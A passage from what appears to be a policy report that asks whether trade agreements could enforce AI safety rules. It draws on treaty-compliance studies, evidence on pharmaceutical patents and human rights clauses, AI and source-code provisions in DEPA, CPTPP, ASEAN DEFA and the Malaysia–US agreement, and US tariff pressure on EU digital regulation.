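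The selection problem affects nearly every study of treaties. To deal with it, a researcher has to estimate what governments would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues define "depth of cooperation" as the difference between that and what the treaty requires, and they admit that any estimate of it will be crude.

They also show why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff if left alone. They agree on a cut, and if one cheats, both go back to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods, *n*. In simplified form, cheating does not pay as long as

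*G* ≤ *L* × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here *G* is what a country gains by cheating once, *L* is what it loses in each period without cooperation, and δ is the present value of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which makes the sum in brackets about 1.85 for a punishment of two periods and 19 for one that never ends. A two-period punishment is enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5 percent. Even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as cuts get deeper.

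The exact figures depend on the example, but the logic applies generally. A demanding treaty may need penalties, though penalties may not be enough. High compliance with a future AI agreement also would not by itself show that the agreement had improved safety. If countries agreed only that large developers must publish a risk framework, which California already requires, they could comply almost perfectly without making anyone safer.

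The selection problem applies less to TRIPS. India had opposed patents on medicines for years and began granting them in 2005 because TRIPS required it. Researchers can be more confident that a treaty caused a legal change when the country acted under an outside deadline, so India became a good place to study the effects of the new rules.

### What patent rules did to the price and supply of medicines

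Before India changed its law, Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia (2006), in *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals*, tried to estimate what the change would cost. They studied quinolones, a family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin. Indian firms were selling copies of these drugs while the American patents on several of them were still in force. The researchers used monthly prices and sales from 1999 and 2000 to estimate how readily Indian buyers switched between products when prices changed, then simulated the same market without the Indian copies.

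In the simulation, the prices of the foreign firms' products rose by 100 to 400 percent without price controls. Even if the government froze prices at their old level, India lost about $305 million a year, half the sales of the whole class of antibiotics that includes quinolones. About $50 million of this was profit that Indian firms no longer earned. Consumers bore the rest, largely because the local brands they lost were easier to find than the foreign ones. Under the same price freeze, the foreign firms gained only $19.6 million a year, about one-sixteenth of India's loss.

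Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that foreign firms might eventually build better distribution networks, so they made a second estimate that counted only the effect of higher prices. That estimate still came to 24 percent of antibiotic sales. They did not estimate the value of new drugs that stronger patents might encourage.

The actual effects were much milder. *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries* (Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal, 2016) tracked about 1,000 drugs sold in India between 2003 and 2011, about a third of which received a patent. Because companies could not easily predict when or how the patent office would decide, the researchers could compare price changes around the date of each patent with those of drugs that had no patent at the time. On average, a patent raised the price by about 3 percent, and the data ruled out an average increase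 of more than 5.3 percent. For a group of newer drugs, first approved in the United States between 1996 and 2004, the increase was about 6 percent. Sales volumes hardly changed.

The simulation removed the Indian copies from the market, but India's 2005 law let many existing manufacturers keep making them if they paid a royalty. Drugs that received a patent had an average of 14.6 sellers in early 2006 and 14.7 in early 2011. The government could also control prices or issue compulsory licences. It seldom did, but the threat may have restrained patent owners. Chaudhuri and colleagues had expected much smaller effects if India used such measures. Weak enforcement may also have limited the effects of the patents.

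The average price increase probably understates the effect on future medicines, because many new drugs will start with a single seller. Where only one firm sold a drug in 2005, a patent raised its price by about 20 percent. The small average increase also meant small rewards for inventors. Duggan and colleagues found little sign that new drugs reached India any faster after the reform.

*Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016) comes to a different conclusion about supply. It traces when 642 new drugs went on sale in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. A decade after their first launch, 45 percent of the drugs had reached ten countries or fewer. Lovastatin, a very profitable cholesterol drug, reached Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its American approval.

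Cockburn and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that a drug not yet sold in a country would go on sale there, and how that chance varied with the country's laws, income and population. Compared with no patents on the drugs themselves, long patents shortened the delay before a drug went on sale by about 55 percent, while short patents made no difference. Price controls lengthened the delay by about 25 percent. The pattern was the same in poorer countries as in rich ones.

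The reason is that any company, including a generic manufacturer, has to pay for local approval, distribution and educating doctors in each country, and it will do so only if it expects to earn the money back. Cockburn and colleagues counted a drug's first appearance in any form, including as a copy, so a delay in their data means that neither the original brand nor a copy was on sale.

Countries with strong patent laws may differ from others in ways that also attract drug companies. Cockburn and colleagues tried to correct for this by looking at changes within each country over time, and by using statistical predictors of its patent and price policies. The estimated effects became larger. With the second method, price controls lengthened delays by more than 80 percent. The estimates range from 25 percent to more than 80 percent depending on the method, but in all of them price controls lengthen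 delays.

Together the three studies describe a trade-off between low prices and early access. A government can keep medicines cheap by refusing patents or capping prices, but some medicines will then arrive later or never. If it grants strong patents, medicines may arrive sooner but at prices many patients cannot pay. The fall in HIV drug prices described earlier shows how large the effect on prices can be. India compromised by granting patents with generous exceptions, but it had a large generic industry to protect, and most poor countries have no such industry.

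### Human rights, labour and environmental clauses

Human rights clauses in trade agreements are closer to AI safety standards than patent rules are because, like safety standards, they protect the public rather than an owner. In *Trading Human Rights*, Hafner-Burton (2005) asked whether these clauses reduce murder, torture and detention without charge by governments. She distinguished "hard" clauses, under which a country can lose trade benefits for abuses, from "soft" clauses, which only state principles.

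Hafner-Burton's data covered more than 170 countries from the 1970s to the early 2000s, with each government's repression rated from 1 to 5 based on Amnesty International's annual reports. She compared countries with and without each kind of clause, controlling for past repression, democracy, income, trade and other differences. Governments bound by hard clauses were less repressive the following year. Soft clauses made no detectable difference, and neither did ratifying the main UN treaties on torture and civil rights.

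Her case studies suggest how the process works. The EU delayed membership talks with Slovakia over its treatment of minorities and political opponents, and by 1999 Slovakia had changed enough for the talks to go ahead. Few trade agreements offer a reward comparable to EU membership. The United States repeatedly refused trade preferences to Côte d'Ivoire, then granted them after its government took modest steps on child labour in cocoa farming and on labour law, although serious abuses of civil and political rights continued. Trade pressure on Zimbabwe, China and Russia failed.

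Selection could also explain the statistical result, because a government that intends to keep torturing people has good reason to refuse a clause that would punish it. Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, tested this with new data on 249 trade agreements and 174 countries between 1977 and 2009. They first reproduced Hafner-Burton's finding, estimating that a hard clause lowered the odds of a worse repression score by about a third. They then matched each of the 1,377 yearly observations of a country with a hard clause to one without, choosing pairs that were similar in trade, democracy and ratification of human rights treaties. After matching, the clauses had no statistically significant effect.

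This is a serious challenge to Hafner-Burton, but it does not prove that the clauses are useless. The matched estimates are imprecise, and in three of the four models the 95 percent margin of error includes the effect that Spilker and Böhmelt found before matching. If a trade agreement had also made a country more democratic, as EU pressure arguably did in Slovakia, comparing that country only with equally democratic ones would hide part of the benefit. Hard clauses may help somewhat, but much of the original result probably reflects which governments agreed to them.

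Slovakia changed its conduct before it gained access, and there is evidence of the same pattern for labour rights. In *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012), Moonhawk Kim found that countries seeking trade agreements with the United States tended to improve labour protection before they signed. Researchers who measure changes only from the date of signing would miss these improvements, or wrongly conclude that only countries that already protected workers well join.

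Spilker and Böhmelt expect their argument to apply to labour and environmental clauses as well, though they did not test this. The most encouraging evidence against them concerns forests. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2024) measured forest loss using satellite images, which governments could not falsify. Forest loss increased after countries signed trade agreements without clauses to protect forests or biodiversity, but not after they signed similar agreements with such clauses. Governments chose which agreements would include the clauses, so selection remains a concern.

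### The study of AI-related trade provisions

The closest statistical work on AI is *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* (Sisto and van der Marel, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank ECIPE. PTAs are preferential trade agreements, in which countries give one another better terms than they give outsiders. Sisto and van der Marel examined whether provisions relevant to AI increase trade, and whether they have to be legally binding to do so.

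Sisto and van der Marel found 537 such provisions in 137 agreements, about 60 percent of them binding. Few concern AI directly. The provisions fall into 22 types, including bans on customs duties on electronic transmissions, rules on data protection and data flows, and protection for trade secrets and source code. For each pair of countries and each year, they calculated how many of these types an agreement covered. They then compared this score with trade in industries where the share of European firms using AI in 2021 was at or above the median.

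The study used a gravity model, the standard tool for analyzing trade between pairs of countries. The model controlled for each country's circumstances in each year, lasting ties between each pair of countries, and the existing trend in their trade. Binding provisions were associated with 13.2 percent more trade in the selected industries, and non-binding provisions with 11.8 percent more.

Both estimates are fragile. They are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent. They lose significance when Sisto and van der Marel add the same provisions with a time lag, or add future provisions to check whether trade had begun to grow before an agreement took effect. Another version of the model, which covers all industries and gives more weight to those that use AI, produces firmer estimates of about 13 percent for binding provisions and 8.5 percent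 for non-binding ones.

The study's link to AI is also rather loose. Its AI-intensive group of industries includes real estate and wood and paper products. Its trade data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and its figures on AI use come from a single later survey. The study is better evidence about digital trade rules in general than about frontier AI.

The study does not measure safety. Some of the provisions it counts could make safety regulation harder, since rules on source code usually stop governments from demanding access to the code as a condition of doing business. An agreement could therefore score higher in this study while leaving regulators with less power to inspect AI systems.

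### Which inferences survive for AI safety

The evidence best supports expecting little from an AI treaty that demands real changes but attaches no consequences. Soft human rights clauses had no detectable effect, and neither did most treaties in Hoffman's review. Sisto and van der Marel's result for non-binding provisions is not a good reason for more optimism, because firms that want to trade will use a helpful rule even if no one enforces it. An AI developer has no similar incentive to delay a profitable model for more testing.

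How large the penalties would have to be depends on what the treaty requires. Reporting incidents is a small burden, so the risk of a modest tariff might be enough to secure compliance. A government that expected a new model to bring a large economic or military advantage would have far more to gain from ignoring violations. In Downs and colleagues' terms, *G* would be very large, and perhaps no realistic tariff would outweigh it. The studies therefore do not support the claim that trade penalties would make an AI safety treaty effective regardless of what it required.

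The evidence moderately supports setting conditions before granting market access rather than relying on punishment afterwards. Slovakia and the countries in Kim's study acted while they still had something to gain. For AI, this would mean requiring a safety law and a working regulator before an agreement takes effect. Such conditions would have less influence over the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based and which other countries could hardly shut out without harming themselves.

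The patent studies also suggest that if a hundred countries each required their own tests, developers might release new models late in small markets, or not at all, as drug companies did. The 55 and 25 percent figures do not apply to AI models, because a company can offer a model over the internet far more cheaply than it can launch a drug. The problem would be smaller still if countries accepted one another's tests. India's experience also shows that nobody can predict the cost of a rule from the treaty text alone, since a forecast that ignored the country's exceptions was far off.

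None of the studies can show whether obeying an AI safety rule would prevent harm. Researchers could measure forest loss from space and repression from Amnesty International's reports, but they have no comparable record of how carefully companies test their models. Incident reports will help a little as more laws require them, but they will be hard to interpret, because a country with many reported incidents may have reckless developers or an unusually good regulator.

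## What trade agreements already say about AI

Governments began adding AI provisions to trade agreements in 2020, mostly as promises to cooperate. The same agreements often contain firmer rules on customs duties, data and source code, some of which limit what a safety regulator can demand from a foreign developer. None of the main published texts requires a government to regulate frontier AI.

### How many agreements cover AI

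The number of trade agreements that cover AI depends on what qualifies as an AI provision. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, looked for clauses that deal with AI by name. They found them in only five of the 214 regional trade agreements with digital provisions that TAPED, a University of Lucerne database of digital trade rules, listed in November 2023. Singapore was a party to four, and the fifth was between Britain and New Zealand. The clauses were 150 to 350 words long, none defined AI, and no party could enforce them.

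In the study described earlier, Sisto and van der Marel counted a much wider range of provisions as AI-related and found them in 137 agreements. About 60 percent of the provisions were binding, but that share is a poor measure of commitments on AI governance. All the provisions on customs duties were binding, and so were most of those on intellectual property, a group that includes trade secrets and source code. Provisions on data flows, and on newer subjects such as AI itself, were mostly non-binding. The study's data cover agreements up to 2022, so both counts miss recent deals.

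### What the clauses do

The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June 2020, set the pattern for cooperation on AI. Its parties promise to try to promote frameworks for the "trusted, safe and responsible" use of AI, and to try to take account of principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability (being able to give reasons for a system's output). Both promises require only some effort, so a government could keep them without achieving anything.

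Britain and Singapore went into more detail in their Digital Economy Agreement of February 2022. According to Li and Tanita, the agreement encourages them to share information about AI laws, enforcement and compliance, and to cooperate on algorithmic transparency and unintended bias. It also endorses risk-based regulation. A British regulator could use the information-sharing clause to ask how Singapore had dealt with a developer that hid a failed test, but Singapore would not have to share its file on the case.

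Some clauses concern standards and test results. Under mutual recognition, a country accepts tests done in another country, so companies don't have to repeat them. The agreement between Britain and Singapore encourages a looser arrangement, in which the two countries' AI rules are compatible. Mutual recognition would save a small country the cost of testing frontier models itself, but would also expose it to any weakness in its partner's tests.

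Some clauses on data flows do bind governments. The CPTPP, which eleven countries signed after the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, requires governments to let companies transfer data abroad. It also bars governments from requiring companies to use local servers, with exceptions for legitimate public policy aims. An AI company can therefore serve a country's customers from data centres that the country's inspectors have no power to enter.

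The CPTPP also requires each party to have a legal framework that protects users' personal information. This is a minimum standard in a digital trade chapter, so negotiators who wanted one for AI safety could use it as a model. But a footnote lets a government meet the requirement with a law that only enforces companies' voluntary privacy commitments. If an AI agreement had a similar footnote, a government could comply by enforcing whatever safety framework each developer had written for itself.

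Other clauses limit regulators directly. Governments promise not to discriminate against foreign digital products, charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, or demand source code as a condition of entering their markets.

### The ASEAN agreement and the WTO text

The newest large agreement is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). A statement by ASEAN (2026) lists AI among the agreement's subjects, along with electronic payments, data governance and cybersecurity. Ministers from ASEAN's eleven members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026, after talks that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, describes it as the group's first standalone, legally binding digital economy agreement. It will enter into force 180 days after the signing, in mid-May 2027.

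A binding agreement can include articles that create no obligations. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, wrote before DEFA's text was final that its provisions on AI and source code set up cooperation without binding obligations. 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, found no published text as of 15 November, so outsiders cannot rule out a firmer AI clause, though one would be surprising. Singapore's deputy prime minister told Cepeda that members differ widely in their regulations and readiness. The agreement lets some countries start a project and others join later.

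Australia, Japan and Singapore led the talks on a wider text, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. WTO's *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (2024) sets out the agreement's 38 articles, which cover subjects such as electronic signatures, paperless customs forms and spam. None is about AI, source code or the free movement of data across borders. The preamble recognises the importance of "safe and responsible development and use of digital technologies" but doesn't require countries to do anything about it. According to CCIA's *Implications of the Privacy Exception in the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2024), a paper by a technology lobby, the three organisers left out subjects such as data rules because they thought the narrower package was the best they could get soon.

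In March 2026, 67 WTO members announced interim arrangements to apply the e-commerce agreement among themselves. They cannot add it to the WTO's own rules without the consent of every member, which they do not have. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan did not object to the content but did object to the group's use of the WTO's director-general and staff. The United States told the same meeting that the deal was not a WTO agreement.

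An AI safety agreement would face the same veto. TRIPS avoided a veto in 1994 because it was part of a package that governments could not realistically refuse, and nobody is offering such a package now.

| Agreement | Status, early December 2026 | What it contains on AI | Source-code clause | Binding AI safety floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPA | In force | Promise to promote safe and responsible use | No | No |
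| Britain–Singapore | In force | Cooperation, information sharing, risk-based approach | Yes | No |
| ASEAN DEFA | Signed; due to take effect in May 2027 | Cooperation, by early accounts | Non-binding, by early accounts | None reported; text unpublished in mid-November |
| WTO e-commerce text | 67 members plan to apply it outside WTO rules | Nothing specific | No | No |

### The moratorium on duties on electronic transmissions

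The e-commerce text would also make permanent a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software or films. WTO members made this promise in May 1998, and it lapsed in March 2026. Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that the moratorium was soft law. It belonged to none of the agreements that WTO dispute settlement covers, so no country could bring a case over a breach. No member ever charged such duties, but Jose thinks the difficulty of collecting them probably mattered more than the promise.

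Governments never settled what the moratorium covered. Suppose a customer downloads a film from abroad for $10. Indonesia read the moratorium as protecting only the transmission, which would let it charge a 10 percent duty, or $1, on the film itself. The United States and its allies thought the moratorium covered the film as well. The e-commerce text adopts their reading.

In 1998 few products crossed borders electronically, so the moratorium cost governments little revenue. As digital trade grew, several developing countries came to see it as lost revenue, and the need to renew it every two years or so gave them something to bargain with. In 2022 a group that included India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to let it expire. At the Yaoundé conference the United States gave up its demand to make the moratorium permanent and asked for an extension to the end of 2030, while Brazil and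 Turkey wanted a two-year extension.

Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council still reached no decision in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. At the end of November, substantive talks had not resumed in any negotiating area (WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)), and ministers will not meet again until 2028. Meanwhile, twenty-three members have promised not to charge one another the duties.

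These promises could make an AI safety agreement harder to enforce. Customers abroad usually reach a frontier model over the internet, so the most direct tariff against a country with careless developers would be a duty on its AI services. On the wide reading, the promises rule out such a duty, so governments that made them might have to retaliate against other exports, such as cars or wine, unless they wrote an exception.

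### Inspecting a frontier model before release

Companies want source-code clauses because a government that required their code as a condition of market entry might leak it or pass it to a local competitor. The wording of these clauses varies a good deal, and the *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) has an unusually broad version.

Suppose an American developer wants to offer a new frontier model in Malaysia and a Malaysian regulator wants to inspect it first. Article 3.4 bars Malaysia from requiring companies to provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. One exception allows a regulator or court to obtain source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The authorities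 must protect the material from unauthorised disclosure.

| What the regulator demands | Likely position under Article 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Source code, after the model has caused a serious incident | Permitted, as a specific investigation |
| Source code of one named model, because the developer's own tests revealed a danger | Probably permitted, as a specific examination |
| Source code of every model above a compute threshold, before release | Doubtful |
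| A copy of the model's weights, before or after release | Probably forbidden, since the exception covers only source code and algorithms |
| Supervised access to the running model, without code or weights | Unclear; it depends on what counts as access to "a particular technology" |
| Inspection of a model that the government itself is buying | Permitted, because the article does not apply to government procurement |

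The exception may not cover routine testing before release, which most safety proposals depend on. Malaysia could argue that each inspection concerns one named model and is therefore specific. The United States could reply that a rule for every model is a general condition of doing business, which the article forbids, and that Malaysia's reading would leave the ban with almost no effect. The American reading seems somewhat stronger. The United States put the same exception into its 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada, but no published ruling has interpreted it.

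By contrast, the European AI Office's power to access a model for evaluation would probably fit within such an exception if the Office used it to examine one provider's compliance. A European-style law that required developers to run their own tests, and let the regulator access the code only when it had questions, would also be legally safer than one that required every developer to deposit its code in advance.

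Safety testers need access to a frontier model more than to its source code, because they learn about it mainly by running it. Its behaviour depends heavily on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. The CPTPP's clause covers only source code, so a regulator could probably still insist on supervised access to the running model. The Malaysian clause is harder to work around because it includes the words "other proprietary knowledge", which probably cover weights. After an accident, Malaysia could demand the code that trained the model but perhaps not the model itself, though this may be careless drafting.

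Malaysia would have some other defences. Article 3.4 lets it require changes to source code that are necessary to comply with its laws, if those laws are consistent with the agreement. Article 7.1 recognises both countries' existing rights under WTO agreements to protect essential security and pursue other public policy aims. A footnote confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, but it is attached to the article on discrimination against American digital services, not the one on source code. No independent panel would settle a disagreement between the two governments, and the United States could act under its own law.

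Better drafting could remove most of the doubt. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, lets regulators and certification bodies examine source code before or after a product goes on sale, to check that it complies with the law. A clause like that would still protect companies from governments that want to copy their software. For AI, it should also cover model weights and access to the running model.

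### What else Malaysia agreed to

The two leaders signed the agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, but it takes effect only after both countries complete their domestic procedures. Its main text never mentions AI, though several articles would affect how Malaysia could regulate AI or trade in it.

Article 2.2 requires Malaysia to admit American goods that meet American or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements", meaning no further tests or certificates. If Malaysia introduced an independent safety test for robots controlled by a frontier model, an American robot that met the applicable American standards could arguably enter without taking it, even if those standards dealt only with wiring and moving parts. The article gives Malaysian goods no matching right in the United States. It covers only goods, so it would not apply to a model that a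 company offers over the internet.

Under Article 3.3, Malaysia must consult the United States before it enters a new digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". The agreement does not define those interests. Article 5.3 is stricter. If Malaysia signs a free trade or preferential economic agreement with such a country and talks fail to resolve American concerns, the United States may end its own deal with Malaysia and restore its earlier tariff. A Malaysian government might therefore hesitate to join a trade pact that required access to American models, even if most of its other trading partners had joined.

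Article 5.1 covers American restrictions on imports from other countries. If the United States restricted a Chinese AI service, for instance, and considered the measure relevant to its economic or national security, it could notify Malaysia. Malaysia would then have to adopt "a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for doing so. The article refers to a "shared" concern, so Malaysia could try to argue that it did not share the American concern.

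Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not undermine those controls by supplying what American companies are not allowed to supply. The United States uses export controls to decide who can buy its most advanced AI chips, so the article could affect which companies can train frontier models. The article does not require those companies to test a model or report an incident.

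Cambodia signed a softer version of these terms on the same day. Under the *Cambodia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), it must follow American import restrictions in a way that does not infringe on its "sovereign interests", and align with export controls case by case, on request. Malaysia assembles and tests many of the world's chips and hosts large data centres, which may explain why the United States asked it for more. On source code, however, Cambodia got the exception for specific investigations but not those for critical infrastructure and government procurement.

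These articles show that a trade agreement can impose technology rules on a partner, including rules that do not yet exist. TRIPS specified the patent term that its signatories would have to grant, whereas Malaysia agreed to match import restrictions that the United States may adopt later. The same technique could keep an AI safety standard current as testing methods improve, but it would let another government decide part of Malaysian law.

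The labour article in the Malaysian agreement also offers a model for minimum AI safety standards. Malaysia must protect internationally recognised labour rights in its law and enforce that law, "including by creating or maintaining necessary institutions". It must also set appropriate penalties and not weaken its protections. It has two years after the agreement takes effect to ban imports made with forced labour. Most of these duties would still make sense if they covered "frontier AI safety" instead of labour rights, so negotiators evidently know how to write such a duty when their governments want one.

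### A venue for safety rules or a restraint on them

Li and Tanita recommend that trade agreements include AI-specific rules for the AI issues that affect trade. They also think agreements can help companies commercialise AI by opening markets and by making it cheaper to comply in several countries through common or mutually recognised standards. Sisto and van der Marel suggest that governments use non-binding cooperation while they work out what they agree on, and adopt binding rules later. DEPA fits this approach, since other countries can join it, as South Korea did in 2024. Trade agreements also have negotiators, regular meetings and, in many cases, a procedure for disputes, all of which a separate AI treaty would have to create.

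The opposing view is that trade negotiators mainly protect companies that sell abroad and treat regulation as a burden. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a 2021 study for German consumer organisations that a source-code clause then under discussion at the WTO could obstruct outside audits of AI systems. The US government came to share part of this worry, and in October 2023 it withdrew its support for rules on source code and data flows in the WTO talks to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies. Two years later, under a different president, it included a source-code clause in its agreement with Malaysia.

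The published texts support the critics' account of what trade agreements do now. Governments have made many of the rules that help exporters binding, but have left AI governance to cooperation. Binding rules on AI governance would not be hard to draft, as the CPTPP's privacy rule and Malaysia's labour duties show, but no government with enough bargaining power has asked for them. The cooperation clauses are also recent. DEPA's dates from June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and few trade ministries then had any reason to think about frontier models.

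An exception for testing before release would be easier to obtain than a minimum safety standard, because it would require nothing of countries that do not want to test. It would also be worth obtaining first. Otherwise, a government could accept a duty to inspect frontier models while an older agreement forbade it to demand access to them, and it would have to break one of the two commitments.

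## How governments now use trade pressure over AI and digital rules

Governments now use most of their trade pressure over technology to weaken regulation. Since 2025 the United States has repeatedly threatened the European Union with tariffs over its rules for large technology companies. It has also imposed tariffs on dozens of countries for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, which resembles the pressure that preceded TRIPS. No major power has yet used tariffs to demand AI safety rules, although the United States used export controls in June 2026 to make one developer withdraw two frontier models.

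### American pressure on European digital rules

The main dispute is over two EU laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how far the largest online platforms can favour their own services, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to deal with illegal content. American officials see both as protectionism aimed at successful American companies, according to Fortune (2025). The European Commission replies that the laws protect consumers and fair competition. Washington also objects to digital services taxes, such as the 3 percent tax France has charged large technology companies since 2019.

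In July 2025 the United States and the European Union made a trade deal at Turnberry, in Scotland. It capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent but left a 50 percent tariff on steel and aluminium. A month later Trump threatened new tariffs, and limits on exports of American chips, against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. This alarmed Brussels more than his earlier threats, which officials had taken as bargaining tactics, because it came after the deal (Euronews, 2025).

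Washington then made the steel tariff its main bargaining chip. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered to lower it if the EU softened its digital rules, as Corlin reported in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees* (2025). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

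In December the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. The companies it named include the French AI developer Mistral, according to Transport Topics. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reports that the office also promised "a similar approach to other countries that pursue an EU-style strategy". This wider threat matters more for the spread of AI rules, because a smaller country that wants to copy a European digital law now has to consider how Washington would react.

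The EU agreed to talk but not to change its laws. In April 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, offered a "digital dialogue" but told reporters he could make no concessions on legislation (Euronews, 2026). ITIF, a Washington think tank, expected little from such talks. Its paper *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) set out how an investigation of the DMA could follow if they failed. In late June the EU ratified the Turnberry deal. One day later, Trump threatened 100% tariffs over digital services taxes (Stan, 2026).

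The dispute escalated in July. On the 21st, 25 members of Congress urged Trump to open trade investigations into European technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million, about $1 billion, under the DMA after finding that it favoured its own services in search results and kept app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its app store. Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google now exceeded 2 percent of the EU budget, as quoted in a Chinese news report (Feng, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*).

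On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

The announcement has had little visible effect. By early December the Trade Representative did not appear to have opened a formal investigation of the EU's digital rules. In October the Trump administration repeated that it would not lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report quoted by the digital-rights campaigner Penfrat (2026). Lutnick had made the same offer eleven months earlier, so neither side seems to have moved much. Steel tariffs of 50 percent were still straining the deal on 1 December, according to Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure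 as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026).

Canada gave way much sooner. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's new digital services tax, and within days Canada announced it would scrap the tax. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States. The EU depends less on American buyers. It also has 450 million consumers whom American companies want to reach, which Steptoe regards as a source of leverage. South Korea and Brazil had differed in a similar way when the United States pressed them over patents in the 1980s.

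### Whether the AI Act was a target

American officials seldom singled out the AI Act. Steptoe judges that the DMA and the DSA concern Washington most. The July letter from members of Congress named the same two laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

The AI Act was still part of the bargaining. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses. It also proposed changes to data protection law. Lutnick met EU officials in Brussels five days later. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that he told them these changes did not go far enough to earn tariff relief on steel.

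It is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed to the delay. TechRepublic's *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules* reports that the plan emerged amid tariff threats and American lobbying. The Commission confirmed "constant contacts" with Washington but insisted on its right to make its own laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives domestic reasons: governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, technical standards were not ready, and the Commission wanted to reduce the burden on companies. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also publicly called for a two-year pause in July 2025.

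The domestic reasons seem sufficient to explain the delay. Parliament and the member states had both accepted the new dates before their talks stalled in late April 2026, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026). They reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026). Without a deal, companies would have had to comply by 2 August with standards that did not yet exist. American pressure may have made the delay easier to justify, but if the Commission meant the delay as a concession, it got nothing visible in return.

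The changes did not alter the duties on frontier developers, and the AI Office's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule, nine days after Trump announced his investigation. So far the United States has not made the EU weaken the part of the Act that most resembles a minimum AI safety standard.

The first large fine on an American developer would test this more severely. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which for a company with a turnover of €30 billion would be €900 million, about the same as the Google fine that provoked Trump in July. Washington would probably react the same way, whatever the safety reasons for the fine. The AI Office must know this, which may be partly why it prefers to begin with dialogue, although its small staff and new powers are enough to explain that preference.

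### How firm the American leverage is

In 2025 Trump imposed most of his country-wide tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign emergencies. Using it, he could threaten a tariff one week and collect it the next. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorise tariffs, as EY (2026) reports. The administration then turned to other laws, which give it less freedom.

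| Legal basis | Tariff | Status, early December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Most country-wide tariffs of 2025 | Supreme Court ruled against them on 20 February 2026 | Law does not authorise tariffs |
| Section 122 | 10% on nearly all imports | Expired in July 2026 after 150 days | Only Congress can extend it |
| Section 301, forced labour | 10% to 12.5% on dozens of economies | In force since 24 July 2026 | Requires an investigation and a finding |
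| Section 301, manufacturing overcapacity | 15% on EU goods, up to 20% on Chinese goods | Proposed; comments due 5 January 2027 | Requires an investigation and a finding |
| Section 232 | 50% on steel and aluminium | In force | Requires a finding that imports threaten national security |

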